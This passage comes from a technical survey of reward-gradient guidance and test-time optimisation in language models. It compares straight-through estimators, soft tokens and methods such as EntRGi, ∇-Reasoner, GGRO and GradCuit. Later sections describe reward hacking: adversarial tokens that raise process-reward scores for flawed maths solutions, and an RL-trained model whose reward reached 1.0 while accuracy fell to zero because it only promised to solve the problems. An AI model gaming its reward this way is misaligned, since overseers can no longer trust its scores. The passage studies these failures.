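which pushes the weights towards an even mixture. This is also exactly the slope of $G$, the reward of the averaged embedding. The same holds for any quadratic reward, because its gradient is linear in the input, so averaging the gradients over sampled tokens gives the gradient at the average embedding. It also holds for the blend. On such a reward, all three inputs push the weights in the same direction on average and differ only in noise. At $p = 0.5$, the slope is always 0 with averaged embeddings, ±4 with real tokens and ±2 with a blend that is half real.

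Liu and colleagues developed ReinMax to approximate the true gradient more closely. It in effect averages the slopes at both tokens. On the curve this gives $(4 - 4)/2 = 0$, the correct answer. Tejaswi and colleagues use the simpler estimator.

The straight-through gradient can even point toward the worse option. *AAC* (2026), a study of estimating distances in graphs, gives a small example with two options that score 2 and 1. If the better option has weight $p$, the relaxed score is $|3p - 1|$. At $p = 0.4$ its slope is +3, which points toward the better option. The straight-through version in *AAC* computes the slope only at the more probable option, here the worse one, and gets −3. Sampling the options would give $0.4 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 3 = -0.6$ on average, which still has the wrong sign.

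### Splitting one distance into two errors

Tejaswi and colleagues describe the choice between the inputs as a trade between two errors. The vocabulary error is the distance from the reward model's input to the nearest real token. The approximation error is the distance between the input and $e_{\text{soft}}$, the vector through which the gradient passes. If $\Delta = \lVert e_{\text{hard}} - e_{\text{soft}} \rVert$, the errors are:

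| Input | Vocabulary error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged embedding | at most $\Delta$ | 0 |
| Real token | 0 | $\Delta$ |
| Blend | at most $(1 - w)\Delta$ | $w\Delta$ |

The blend lies on the line between the average and the sampled token, so its distances to the two ends always add up to $\Delta$. It can shift error from one column to the other but cannot remove it from both. Tejaswi and colleagues argue that entropy is a good guide to the split. When entropy is low, $\Delta$ is small and the average is safe, but when entropy is high, the average is far from every token and the reward model needs input closer to real text. They call the blend a strict improvement over real tokens at every entropy level. That conclusion assumes that the reward model's scores stay reliable near real tokens, but the assumption doesn't establish how quickly its gradients become unreliable.

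Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, and the model gives A and B a probability of 50% each. The entropy is $\log 2$, half its maximum of $\log 4$, so $w = 0.5$. If A's embedding is 0 and B's is 1, the average is 0.5. If the sampled token is B, the blend is 0.75, and both errors are 0.25. On the curve $r(e)$, the average scores 1, B scores 0 and the blend scores 0.75, so moving halfway to the real token removes only a quarter of the false reward.

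With a realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, entropy reaches half its maximum when about 316 tokens are equally likely, and few positions are more uncertain than that. Tejaswi and colleagues measured a maximum entropy of about 11 and describe 4 to 6 as moderate to high, which corresponds to weights of 0.36 to 0.55. So EntRGi's inputs are mostly closer to averaged embeddings than to real tokens.

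Zhu and colleagues also prefer averaged embeddings, because their error bound for averaging is second-order in the spread of the embeddings, while their bound for a straight-through gradient with Gumbel noise is first-order in the distance between hard and soft tokens. The advantage is small when one of two tokens dominates, because the variance and the average distance both shrink in proportion to the other token's weight. For example, if the dominant token has a weight of 0.99 and the tokens are 1 apart, the variance is about 0.01 and the average distance is about 0.02.

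### Results on finished text

For the main test, Tejaswi and colleagues generated four responses per prompt with Dream-7B and scored the finished text with the same 1.7-billion-parameter reward model that had guided it. These are the rewards on RewardBench-2, with standard errors over five seeds, at two sampling temperatures:

| Input | Best of four, temp. 0.1 | Average, temp. 0.1 | Best of four, temp. 0.7 | Average, temp. 0.7 |
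|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.18 ± 0.22 | 0.05 ± 0.23 | 2.99 ± 0.23 | 1.38 ± 0.29 |
| Averaged embeddings | 2.19 ± 0.19 | 1.62 ± 0.17 | 3.95 ± 0.28 | 2.23 ± 0.24 |
| Real tokens (APS) | 2.95 ± 0.21 | 1.47 ± 0.20 | 3.62 ± 0.27 | 1.80 ± 0.24 |
| Blend (EntRGi) | 3.07 ± 0.22 | 1.62 ± 0.18 | 3.91 ± 0.30 | 2.20 ± 0.26 |

At the low temperature, the blend's best response out of four scored 0.88 points higher than that of averaged embeddings, but their average scores were equal, so the whole advantage came from a wider spread. Averaged embeddings add no randomness to the gradient, which leaves four attempts at a low temperature much alike, whereas sampled tokens make them differ. At the higher temperature, ordinary sampling already provides variety, and averaging was no worse than the blend.

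The average over all four responses leaves out the effect of selection. On the three prompt sets, guidance changed it by these amounts:

| Prompts and temperature | Averaged embeddings | Real tokens | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench-2, 0.1 | +1.57 | +1.42 | +1.57 |
| JudgeBench, 0.1 | +0.01 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| RM-Bench, 0.1 | −0.43 | −0.56 | −0.27 |
| RewardBench-2, 0.7 | +0.85 | +0.42 | +0.82 |
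| JudgeBench, 0.7 | +0.97 | +0.21 | +0.86 |
| RM-Bench, 0.7 | +0.31 | −0.32 | +0.43 |

Averaged embeddings beat real tokens in every row. They differ from the blend by at most 0.16 points, which is within the noise, and neither is consistently ahead. On RM-Bench at the low temperature, all three methods made the average response worse.

The blend has better support from a separate judge model, which rated it highest in all six settings. At the low temperature, it led averaged embeddings by 0.10 to 0.17 on a five-point scale, well beyond the standard errors. At the higher temperature, the lead was only 0.01 to 0.03. The paper doesn't specify whether the judge rated only the best of the four responses. If it did, the wider spread could also explain the low-temperature lead.

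Tejaswi and colleagues also reversed the weighting, using more of the real token where the model was certain. On RewardBench-2 at the higher temperature, the average reward fell from 2.20 to 1.79, about the same as with real tokens alone. They take this as support for weighting by entropy. But entropy rarely goes far above half its maximum, so the reversed weights are also larger at most positions. The test therefore changed how much of the real token was used overall, as well as the positions where it was used most. Comparing EntRGi with a constant weight of the same mean would separate these two effects.

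Guidance also slows generation. In a speed test on 32 prompts, guidance with three gradient updates per step ran about half as fast as unguided best-of-4, so a fair comparison would be with unguided best-of-8. The best reward was 2.09 with two unguided responses, 2.49 with four and 2.80 with the blend. If the scores follow a bell curve, unguided best-of-8 would also reach about 2.8. The blend's average reward was still higher, at 1.83 compared with 1.09 without guidance, which matters when every response needs to be good.

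The surviving shares can't be calculated from the changes in average reward alone, because the relaxed rewards needed for the denominators are missing. Even with those rewards, the shares would not be enough to rank the three inputs. With APS, the reward model already scores real tokens during optimisation, so the surviving share could be near 100%, but the text could still be worse than with averaged embeddings if the gradient led to a smaller gain.

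### When the two models have different vocabularies

LLaDA-8B, the other diffusion language model in these tests, shares only about half its vocabulary with its two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. Tokens missing from a reward model's vocabulary get zero vectors, so an averaged embedding loses only those tokens' contribution, while sampling a missing token makes the whole position zero.

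Guidance still raised the reward of the finished text in most cases. These are the changes in average reward at a temperature of 0.7:

| Reward model and prompts | Averaged embeddings | Real tokens | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, RewardBench-2 | +0.53 | +0.55 | +0.77 |
| Llama-based, JudgeBench | +0.37 | +0.07 | +0.31 |
| Llama-based, RM-Bench | +0.19 | −0.35 | +0.16 |
| Qwen-based, RewardBench-2 | +0.75 | +0.33 | +0.79 |
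| Qwen-based, JudgeBench | +0.32 | −0.04 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-based, RM-Bench | +0.40 | +0.04 | +0.46 |

With the blend, the same small Qwen-based reward model raised the average for Dream, whose tokenizer matches, by 0.69 points on RewardBench-2 and 0.22 on RM-Bench. LLaDA's gains were no smaller, at 0.79 and 0.46, so its mismatched tokenizer did not obviously reduce them. The comparison is rough because the language models also differ in other ways. The mismatch may matter little because the most common tokens are in both vocabularies, so missing tokens probably make up a much smaller share of ordinary text than of the vocabulary.

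### Training on soft tokens and testing on real ones

Reward gradients can also change the language model itself, so that it needs no guidance afterwards. Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The model generates up to 64 soft tokens by Gumbel-softmax sampling, and each soft token becomes part of its own input for the next position. A sentiment classifier scores the soft sequence, and the gradient runs back through the whole chain to the model's weights. GRADE-STE, a variant, uses real tokens going forward and a straight-through gradient going back. After 250 training steps, Nel tested both with ordinary sampled tokens on prompts from 25,000 new reviews:

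| Method | Reward late in training | Test reward on ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE, soft tokens | about 0.35 | 0.590 |
| GRADE-STE, real tokens | about 0.75 | 0.763 |
| REINFORCE, no reward gradient | about 0.55 | 0.617 |
| PPO, no reward gradient | about 0.5 | 0.510 |

With plain GRADE, the real text scored 0.24 points higher than the soft tokens. The change of prompts could explain part of this, but the high temperature is a more likely cause. Nel planned to lower it from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, so it was still about 1.8 at step 250. GRADE mixes the 256 most probable tokens at each position. If one of them has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest equally, a temperature of 2 reduces its weight to 38% before any noise is added. The classifier was therefore scoring heavy mixtures of tokens, which ordinary sampling replaced with single tokens. Even if Nel had reported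 the starting rewards, the share of the gain that survived would mean little here, because the soft score may never have risen above the untrained model's.

GRADE-STE had almost no gap, as expected, because its training reward was already the reward for ordinary sampled tokens. Its success at such a high temperature is more surprising. Liu and colleagues found that straight-through Gumbel-softmax works best at temperatures of 1 or below, though they tested it on a small image model.

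Averaged embeddings did well in Dream but badly in GRADE. One difference is that Dream itself receives only real tokens and blanks, while in GRADE the language model also has to continue from its own averaged embeddings, and errors can build up over 64 positions. Nel reports exploding gradients for the soft version of GRADE, with a standard deviation of 68.44, compared with 0.003 for GRADE-STE and 0.050 for REINFORCE. GRADE-STE's low figure doesn't necessarily mean its gradients are less noisy, since smaller gradients also have a smaller standard deviation. Nel doesn't report how much the test rewards vary between training runs.

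### Training on text that guidance has already produced

RGRL, the training method from Tejaswi and colleagues, updates the diffusion model's weights using real text rather than soft tokens. For each prompt, the model generates four guided responses, and training then makes those finished responses more probable. No reward gradient reaches the weights, and any reward lost in rounding is lost before training starts.

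RGRL reached higher rewards over 500 training steps than diffu-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses only the reward model's scores. The largest advantage was 0.90 points for Dream and 0.52 for LLaDA, whose tokenizer doesn't match the reward model's. RGRL took less time in only one of four settings, because computing reward gradients slows every step.

It isn't clear how much of the 0.90-point advantage comes from what the model learned. Tejaswi and colleagues plot the average reward of the responses for each prompt but don't say whether RGRL's responses were still guided. If they were, part of the advantage comes from the guidance. In the speed test, guidance without any training raised Dream's average reward by 0.35 points, with the same reward model and the same single gradient update per step. Scoring unguided responses from the trained model would show how much it learned.

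RGRL also gives all four responses equal weight, regardless of score. Where guidance lowers the average reward, as it did on RM-Bench at the low temperature, this would train the model on worse text than it writes unaided. Keeping only guided responses that outscore an unguided one would prevent this, but would require generating one extra response per prompt.

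## What if the gradient only proposes changes and real text is scored?

A method can avoid relying on relaxed reward by using the gradient only to suggest changes. It converts each suggestion to real text, scores that text, and keeps the change only if the score rises. A misleading gradient then wastes computation but doesn't lower the response's reward. Several recent methods work roughly like this and get better results than a single unaided answer. It is harder to tell how much the gradient contributes, because drawing extra samples and keeping the best one also improves results.

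### How ∇-Reasoner changes a token

∇-Reasoner, which Wang and colleagues designed for mathematical reasoning, settles a response one token at a time:

1. The language model writes a complete draft, and the method saves the logits at every position.
2. The optimiser takes 20 gradient steps on all these logits together, to raise both the reward and the probability of the text under the language model.
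3. The method samples only the next token from the optimised logits. If it differs from the draft's, the language model writes a new ending, and the token stays only if the new response scores higher.

In a simplified example from the paper, Josh buys a house for \$80,000, spends \$50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The draft calculates the new value as 80,000 × 1.5 = 120,000 and concludes that he lost \$10,000. The optimiser proposes replacing "×" with "+", so the calculation now starts with "80,000 +". A later change replaces 120,000 with 200,000, which leads to the correct profit of \$70,000.

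In the basic algorithm, the model writes a fresh draft at every position, and a fresh draft can score lower than the previous one. The full version reuses the winning response as the next draft. Every replacement must then beat the response it replaces, so the final response cannot score lower than the first draft. (Retokenising the finished string could still change the score slightly.)

Suppose the draft scores 2.0 and the optimised sequence scores 5.0 inside the optimiser, but the response written after the new token scores only 1.4. ∇-Reasoner rejects the token and keeps the draft. The failed attempt used 20 optimisation steps and required one new ending. If the next proposal leads to a response that scores 2.6, the 0.6 gain is measured on real text. The share of the optimiser's gain that survives rounding is of little use here because the 5.0 plays no part in the decision.

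Wang and colleagues also prove that noisy gradient steps would eventually sample from the same kind of target distribution as SEA's, provided that the language model can score continuous inputs. The proof doesn't cover decoded text, and the experiments use only 20 steps and no noise, so only the comparison in step 3 protects the text reward.

Without shortcuts, this protection is very slow, often taking several hours for a single problem. The straight-through estimator computes the gradient at real tokens, so the gradient stays the same until the most probable token changes at some position. Reusing it until then avoids 63.8% of the model calls needed for gradients. The method also skips positions where the model is confident or the gradient is small, which removes 89.2% of the optimisation steps. It stops proposing changes after eight drafts, including the first.

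### Accuracy on mathematics problems

Wang and colleagues compared ∇-Reasoner with best-of-8 and with majority voting, which samples eight answers and returns the most common one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion:

| Language model and test | Single answer | Majority of 8 | Best-of-8 | ∇-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
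| Qwen base, MATH-500 | 43.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen base, AMC | 33.0 | 49.4 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen instruct, MATH-500 | 71.2 | 76.6 | 77.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen instruct, AMC | 43.0 | 55.5 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| Qwen instruct, AIME 2024 | 5.3 | 25.0 | 22.5 | 26.6 |
| Qwen instruct, AIME 2025 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama instruct, MATH-500 | 40.6 | 54.8 | 52.2 | 55.8 |
| Llama instruct, AMC | 19.3 | 25.7 | 26.1 | 28.9 |

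∇-Reasoner beat best-of-8 in every comparison, but often narrowly. On MATH-500 with the base model, ∇-Reasoner gained 27.2 points over a single answer, and best-of-8 gained 26.4. The difference of 0.8 points is four questions out of 500 in a single run. The leads with the instruct models were larger, at 2.6 and 3.6 points on the same test. Majority voting, which doesn't use a reward model, did better on AIME 2025 with both Qwen models.

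Using a reward model twice as large raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 0.3 on AMC. Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy for a version that keeps the acceptance test but drops the gradient.

### How often the test accepts a proposal

The test's reported rejection rates were 32.8% with the base Qwen model, 28.9% with the instruct Qwen model and 40.1% with Llama, so it accepted about 60% to 71% of proposals. For comparison, about 66% of the responses in best-of-8 fail to beat all earlier ones, because the $k$-th independent sample is the best so far with probability $1/k$, which averages 34% over eight samples.

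Best-of-8 is a weak baseline for this purpose because every sample starts from scratch, while ∇-Reasoner keeps the beginning of a response that has already done well. A closer control would resample the same positions from the unoptimised logits. The proposal and the draft would then come from the same distribution, so the proposal would win about half the time at first, and less often once the draft had won some comparisons. Acceptance rates above 50% therefore suggest that optimisation improves the proposals. Some of this improvement may come from the fluency term, which can replace an unlikely token in the draft even without the reward.

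The rates are surprisingly high given the published settings. With 20 steps of at most 0.01, the optimiser can move a logit by about 0.2. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, this changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most about 2.2. Even if the choice of token always decided which response scored higher, the acceptance rate could rise from 50% to only about 69%. The instruct model's 71% may count the first draft as an acceptance, as the best-of-8 calculation does. Without that draft, the rate would be about 67%.

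### Nudging the model where it is uncertain

GGRO, the method for which Lin and Zhang re-tested SEA, works on segments instead of single tokens. A new segment starts wherever the entropy of the language model's next-token distribution exceeds a threshold. The model first writes the segment unaided. GGRO then uses the reward gradient at the segment's first position to estimate linearly how placing each vocabulary token there would affect the reward. It puts the token with the highest estimated reward at the start, and the model continues from it to the next high-entropy position. With the larger model, GGRO generates eight candidates this way and keeps the one with the highest reward.

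The linear estimate can be badly wrong. On the earlier curve $r(e)$, it would put token B 4 points above token A, although both score 0. GGRO would generate a segment starting with B, but scoring it would show no improvement, so that candidate would be wasted.

As printed, the formula for choosing the token favours tokens predicted to lower the reward. This is presumably a misprinted sign, since it contradicts the stated aim. If the code had the same error, the selection step could partly hide it, because the unaided segment would be chosen over a bad candidate.

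GGRO's test is weaker than ∇-Reasoner's because it scores unfinished responses, while developers usually train reward models on complete ones. Lin and Zhang rely on earlier research that found a strong correlation between the rewards of a self-contained segment and the full response. Despite this correlation, a segment that scores well can still lead to a worse ending, so GGRO's final response can score lower than one generated without GGRO.

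These are its results against best-of-64, on the same tests as SEA:

| Measure | 8B: best-of-64 | 8B: GGRO | 3B: best-of-64 | 3B: GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 34.3% | 26.2% | 65.9% | 59.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Helpfulness score | 8.67 | 8.75 | 8.11 | 8.11 |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 92.8% | 94.3% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 52.5% | 54.0% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

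Safety clearly improved with both models, although the 8B model also refused harmless requests more often, such as one for Minnie Mouse's home address. The other differences are small. When Gemini compared the 8B responses directly, it rated GGRO's better on 45.3% of prompts and best-of-64's better on 44.7%.

Safety also depended on how often GGRO inserted tokens. On 100 harmful requests, attacks succeeded 38% of the time when it inserted a token at 6.3% of positions, and 26% of the time at 9.7%. Inserting tokens at up to 16.2% of positions lowered the success rate by only one more point.

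### Changing hidden states but scoring text

Other methods optimise hidden states but still compute the reward from decoded text. *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with an earlier one, LatentSeek, which adjusts the last hidden states that produce the first part of an answer. The model's output layer turns each adjusted vector into a token, the model generates the rest as usual, and a scorer scores the finished answer.

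LatentSeek cannot send a gradient from the scorer back through the choice of tokens. Instead, it calculates how to move each vector $z_i$ to make its own token $x_i$ more probable, and multiplies that direction by the reward $R$:

$$R(x) \, \nabla_{z_i} \log \pi(x_i \mid z_i) .$$

This is a policy gradient. If the model samples its tokens at random, the update points on average towards a higher expected reward on real text, with no contribution from blended embeddings.

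In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the language model itself checks whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 0 if the model judges it correct, which ends the search, and −1 otherwise. A reward of −1 makes the tokens in the rejected answer less probable but doesn't indicate which ones would be better.

LatentSeek also picks each early token using only that token's vector, which can produce mismatches like "New Angeles". In one example, the optimised answer contains "that that" and is still wrong.

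GradCuit avoids this by leaving all the writing to the language model. It inserts a few vectors at a middle layer, between the prompt and the answer, and initialises them with the hidden states of a sentence about thinking step by step. Every answer token can attend to these vectors, so the update for each vector uses the whole answer:

$$\sum_t R(x) \, \nabla_{z_i} \log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z, c) ,$$

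where $c$ is the prompt. After each update, the model writes a complete new answer and checks it, up to ten times. GradCuit always takes the most probable token instead of sampling, so the update is only a rough version of the policy gradient. But it never converts a vector into a token, so there is no rounding step to lose reward.

GradCuit answered 64.5% of questions correctly, averaged over five language models, three sets of questions and two answer formats, compared with 57.9% for a single answer and 60.8% for LatentSeek. Majority voting over five answers reached 62.1%, and best-of-5, using the same yes-or-no check, reached 60.1%.

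### When the optimised vectors never become text

Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), in *Thinking on the Fly*, optimise vectors without decoding anything until the end. Their method, LTPO, appends a few placeholder vectors to the prompt. At each step it adds random noise to them, runs the language model once, and measures how confident the model's predictions are at those positions. For one position, the confidence is

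$$C = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{v \in \text{top } k} \log P(v) .$$

This number is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other tokens in the top $k$ then have very negative log probabilities. With $k = 3$, an even split gives 1.10, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08.

LTPO then moves the vectors in the direction of the noise it has just tried, by an amount proportional to the reward. The confidence used as the reward is always positive, so the vectors move towards bad noise too, but less than towards good noise. After at most 20 steps, the model writes its answer.

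The placeholder vectors have no text version to compare rewards with, so the share of the gain that survives rounding is undefined. Only the final answer shows whether higher confidence helped, and sometimes it didn't. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest multiple of 30 that contains only the digits 0 and 2. The vectors that led to the wrong answer, 120, had a higher reward (6.375) than those that led to the right answer, 2220 (4.781).

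LTPO raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on five mathematics tests from 42.35% to 48.66%. Adding the placeholders without optimising them raised it to 45.94%, which is more than half of the gain. Ye and colleagues also chose LTPO's settings separately for each test. With one fixed group of settings, LTPO averaged 46.83%. It then did slightly worse than the unoptimised placeholders on the three larger tests, and its average was higher only because it solved one more problem on each of the two 30-problem tests.

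LTPO is fast because it skips the text. It took about 21 seconds per problem on average, compared with more than 500 for LatentSeek, which writes a full answer after every update. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method with a different internal signal. It trains a temporary adapter so that the model can reconstruct the question from its soft tokens. This signal also doesn't test whether the answer is correct.

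### Does the gradient beat more sampling?

A method that writes several candidates and keeps the best would improve responses even if its proposals were random. To show that the gradient helps, an experiment has to apply the same test to proposals made without it. Lin and Zhang did this for GGRO by sampling the candidate segments directly from the 8B language model:

| Version | Successful attacks | ARC-Challenge accuracy | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
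|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 54.0% | 84.0% | 44.1% |
| GGRO without the gradient | 38.0% | 93.0% | 52.9% |
| Full GGRO | 26.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% |

The gradient accounts for 12 of the 28 points by which GGRO reduced successful attacks, far more than the variation between runs. On the reasoning tests, it added 2 of the 11 points gained on one and 1.1 of the 9.9 gained on the other, or about two questions on each test.

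Safety and reasoning may differ because of how often the model samples good continuations without the gradient's help. In the safety test, it may rarely sample a refusal after the forced promise to help. Selection can't find a refusal that isn't among the candidates, but a gradient can propose a token the model would hardly ever choose. On reasoning questions, the model already produces good continuations fairly often, so selection alone finds most of them.

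Both versions in this test chose among the same number of candidates, but the gradient takes extra time. Judging from Lin and Zhang's running times, this seems acceptable on long answers. For 100 questions, GGRO took 274 minutes on ARC-Challenge and 367 on MMLU-Pro, while best-of-64 took 1,092 and 1,293. On the shorter helpfulness responses, GGRO took longer, 252 minutes compared with 201, and scored nearly the same. Lin and Zhang don't give running times for the safety test, where the gradient helped most.

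Yu and colleagues tested GradCuit with random directions in place of the gradient. Across 15 combinations of language model and question set, a single answer was correct 60.5% of the time. Adding the step-by-step sentence raised this to 62.0%. Changing that sentence's vectors at random raised it to about 64.2%, and using the gradient instead raised it to 66.6%. So the gradient contributed about 40% of the total gain. Random changes helped because each one gives the model a new answer to check, which is a form of extra sampling.

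However, the gradient steps were more than a hundred times as long as the random ones. The gradient version moved each of the tens of thousands of numbers in the vectors by about 0.001, while the random version's entire step had a length of 0.001. Longer random steps might have done better, or they might have made the answers incoherent.

GradCuit generated an average of 2.42 answers per question, fewer than the five used for majority voting and best-of-5. But each update needs a backward pass, and GradCuit must generate its answers one after another, while the five samples can be generated in parallel. The sampling baselines used a temperature of 1.0, which may have made their individual answers worse than GradCuit's.

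Whether ∇-Reasoner is more efficient than sampling depends on how one measures computation. Wang and colleagues count model calls, and ∇-Reasoner needs up to 40.2% fewer than the sampling baselines. But a single call can either generate one token or process a whole sequence in parallel, which takes far more arithmetic. On 83 AMC problems, ∇-Reasoner used $2.46 \times 10^{17}$ operations, about 26 times as many as best-of-8, which used $9.54 \times 10^{15}$. With as many operations as ∇-Reasoner, best-of-N could draw about 206 responses per problem instead of eight.

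∇-Reasoner and best-of-8 are much closer in running time, because GPUs process long sequences more efficiently than they generate single tokens. In a simulation with large batches on eight GPUs, ∇-Reasoner took 152 seconds and best-of-8 took 136, so best-of-9 would take about as long as ∇-Reasoner. One more sample would probably not close the gap on most of the tests, but 198 more might. On a busy server, ∇-Reasoner's extra arithmetic would also slow down other requests.

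∇-Reasoner stays above best-of-N on Wang and colleagues' scaling curves, but those curves also measure computation in model calls. A more direct test would run the same algorithm with tokens sampled from the original logits and use the saved computation for more drafts.

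## Does a reward that survives rounding mean better text?

∇-Reasoner keeps a change only when the reward of the real text rises. This protects against vectors that score well but decode badly. It doesn't help when the reward model overrates the text itself. The surviving share measures the loss between the relaxed reward and the text reward, but not any gap between the text reward and the quality that the reward model was meant to measure, such as helpfulness or correctness.

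In the running example, the vectors raise the reward from 1 to 5 and the decoded text scores 2, so a quarter of the gain survives rounding. Suppose human raters give the starting text 7 out of 10 and the decoded text 6. The text has then become worse even though its reward rose. A better rounding procedure that found a text with a reward of 4 might produce an even worse text.

### Reward over-optimisation

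A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so its score is only a proxy for quality. Over-optimisation means raising the proxy so far that quality falls. To measure this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

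For best-of-N, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) ,$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected responses and the language model's ordinary ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the gain peaks when N is about 150 and then shrinks, although the proxy's score keeps rising.

Part of the second loss is simple noise. If the proxy equals quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is a fixed fraction of the gain in the proxy:

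$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}} .$$

If the noise in the proxy's score and true quality have equal variances, half the gain in score is a gain in quality. Noise of this kind shrinks the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, where the proxy's score no longer tracks quality. Gradient methods probably run a greater risk of this than best-of-N, because best-of-N can only return text the language model wrote unaided.

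Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under fairly general conditions, expected quality under best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. So if quality has risen and then started to fall, drawing more samples won't raise it again. The proof covers methods that select among samples, not methods that rewrite a response by following a gradient.

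The amount of preference data also limits how much quality optimisation can add. In a simplified model, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the true gain is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}} ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among responses, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward closely followed the square root of $\log M$, though $\log M$ itself fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Going by the square root alone, 500 times as much data raises the limit by only about 40%. The bound assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside the pair, whereas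 real reward models do generalise, so it is better as a guide to the trend than to the actual limit.

### A gain that survives and is worth nothing

Process reward models score each step of a solution, usually in mathematics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tried to raise these models' scores for flawed solutions to competition problems. Two of the three models they tested, both Skywork models, estimate the chance that a solution will succeed. The third, a Qwen model, looks for the first wrong step, so the researchers used its lowest step score.

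They first added a single free vector to the flawed solutions and optimised it against Skywork-1.5B. That one vector was enough to raise the average reward substantially. They then optimised token weights, with an entropy penalty that grew during the run to push the weights towards real tokens. These are the average rewards for eight flawed solutions:

| Reward model | Nothing added | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
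|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |

With Skywork-1.5B, the same 100 tokens also raised the reward of eight flawed solutions from the following year's competition, from 0.305 to 0.924. The tokens did not correct any of the reasoning, so the gain does not reflect better mathematics.

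The surviving share must still have been high. Tiwari and colleagues don't report a relaxed reward for the 100 tokens, but this model's score is a probability and can't exceed 1, so no soft input could have gained more than 0.763 points over the starting score. The near-discrete tokens gained 0.717. If fully rounding those tokens didn't change the score, at least 94% of any relaxed gain survived.

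The other two models were much harder to exploit. On the new problems, 100 tokens raised Skywork-7B's score by 0.058 and lowered Qwen's by 0.042. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to exploit, and that scoring by the lowest step protects Qwen because raising one step's score can lower another's. They report the free-vector test only for Skywork-1.5B, so it's unclear whether free vectors also fail to exploit the other models, or whether they succeed and converting them to real tokens removes the exploits.

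Qwen resisted this attack but was still unsafe as a training target. In a separate experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of one reward model at a time. With Skywork-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the language model stopped solving the problems and wrote only a sentence saying it would solve them step by step. The paper summarises the two runs as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. Rounding played no part in these results, since the language model wrote ordinary text throughout.

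### Reward and accuracy in SEA's mathematics tests

SEA, which optimises a whole response before decoding and rewriting it, offers a more favourable case. Yuan and colleagues measured both reward and accuracy on 200 problems from each of two mathematics sets, with a 1-billion-parameter instruct model:

| Method | GSM8K reward | GSM8K accuracy | MATH reward | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | −1.44 | 32.0% | 6.19 | 27.5% |
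| Best-of-8 | −1.22 | 42.5% | 4.84 | 19.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 0.47 | 46.0% | 6.49 | 15.5% |
| Best-of-64 | 1.78 | 57.0% | 7.41 | 16.0% |
| SEA | 7.28 | 58.0% | 10.83 | 32.0% |

On MATH, best-of-64 raised the reward from the untouched model's 6.19 to 7.41, while accuracy fell from 27.5% to 16%. This may not be over-optimisation, because best-of-8 has a lower reward than the untouched model. Picking the best of eight samples can't lower the average reward if all the responses come from the same distribution. The untouched model probably ran with different settings, such as a lower sampling temperature, which could also explain its higher accuracy. Between best-of-8 and best-of-64, the reward rose by 2.57 points and accuracy fell by seven questions out of 200, a drop that could be chance.

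SEA raised both reward and accuracy on MATH, so there is no sign that increasing the reward made its answers less accurate. Accuracy rose by nine questions out of 200, which could be due to chance.

The GSM8K results are more informative about what the extra reward is worth. SEA's average reward was 5.5 points higher than best-of-64's, but it answered only two more questions correctly. For two responses to the same prompt, a 5.5-point gap means a predicted 99.6% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. People may prefer a solution for its clarity as well as its answer, so the extra reward need not be wrong. But the goal in this test was to improve accuracy, and the extra reward added almost nothing to it.

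### SEA's own test for reward hacking

Yuan and colleagues also checked whether SEA exploits its reward model more than best-of-N does. They had three language models judge the responses and compared the win rates with the KL divergence from the original model:

| Method | KL divergence | Wins, judged by GPT-4o | Wins, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Wins, judged by Qwen-Max |
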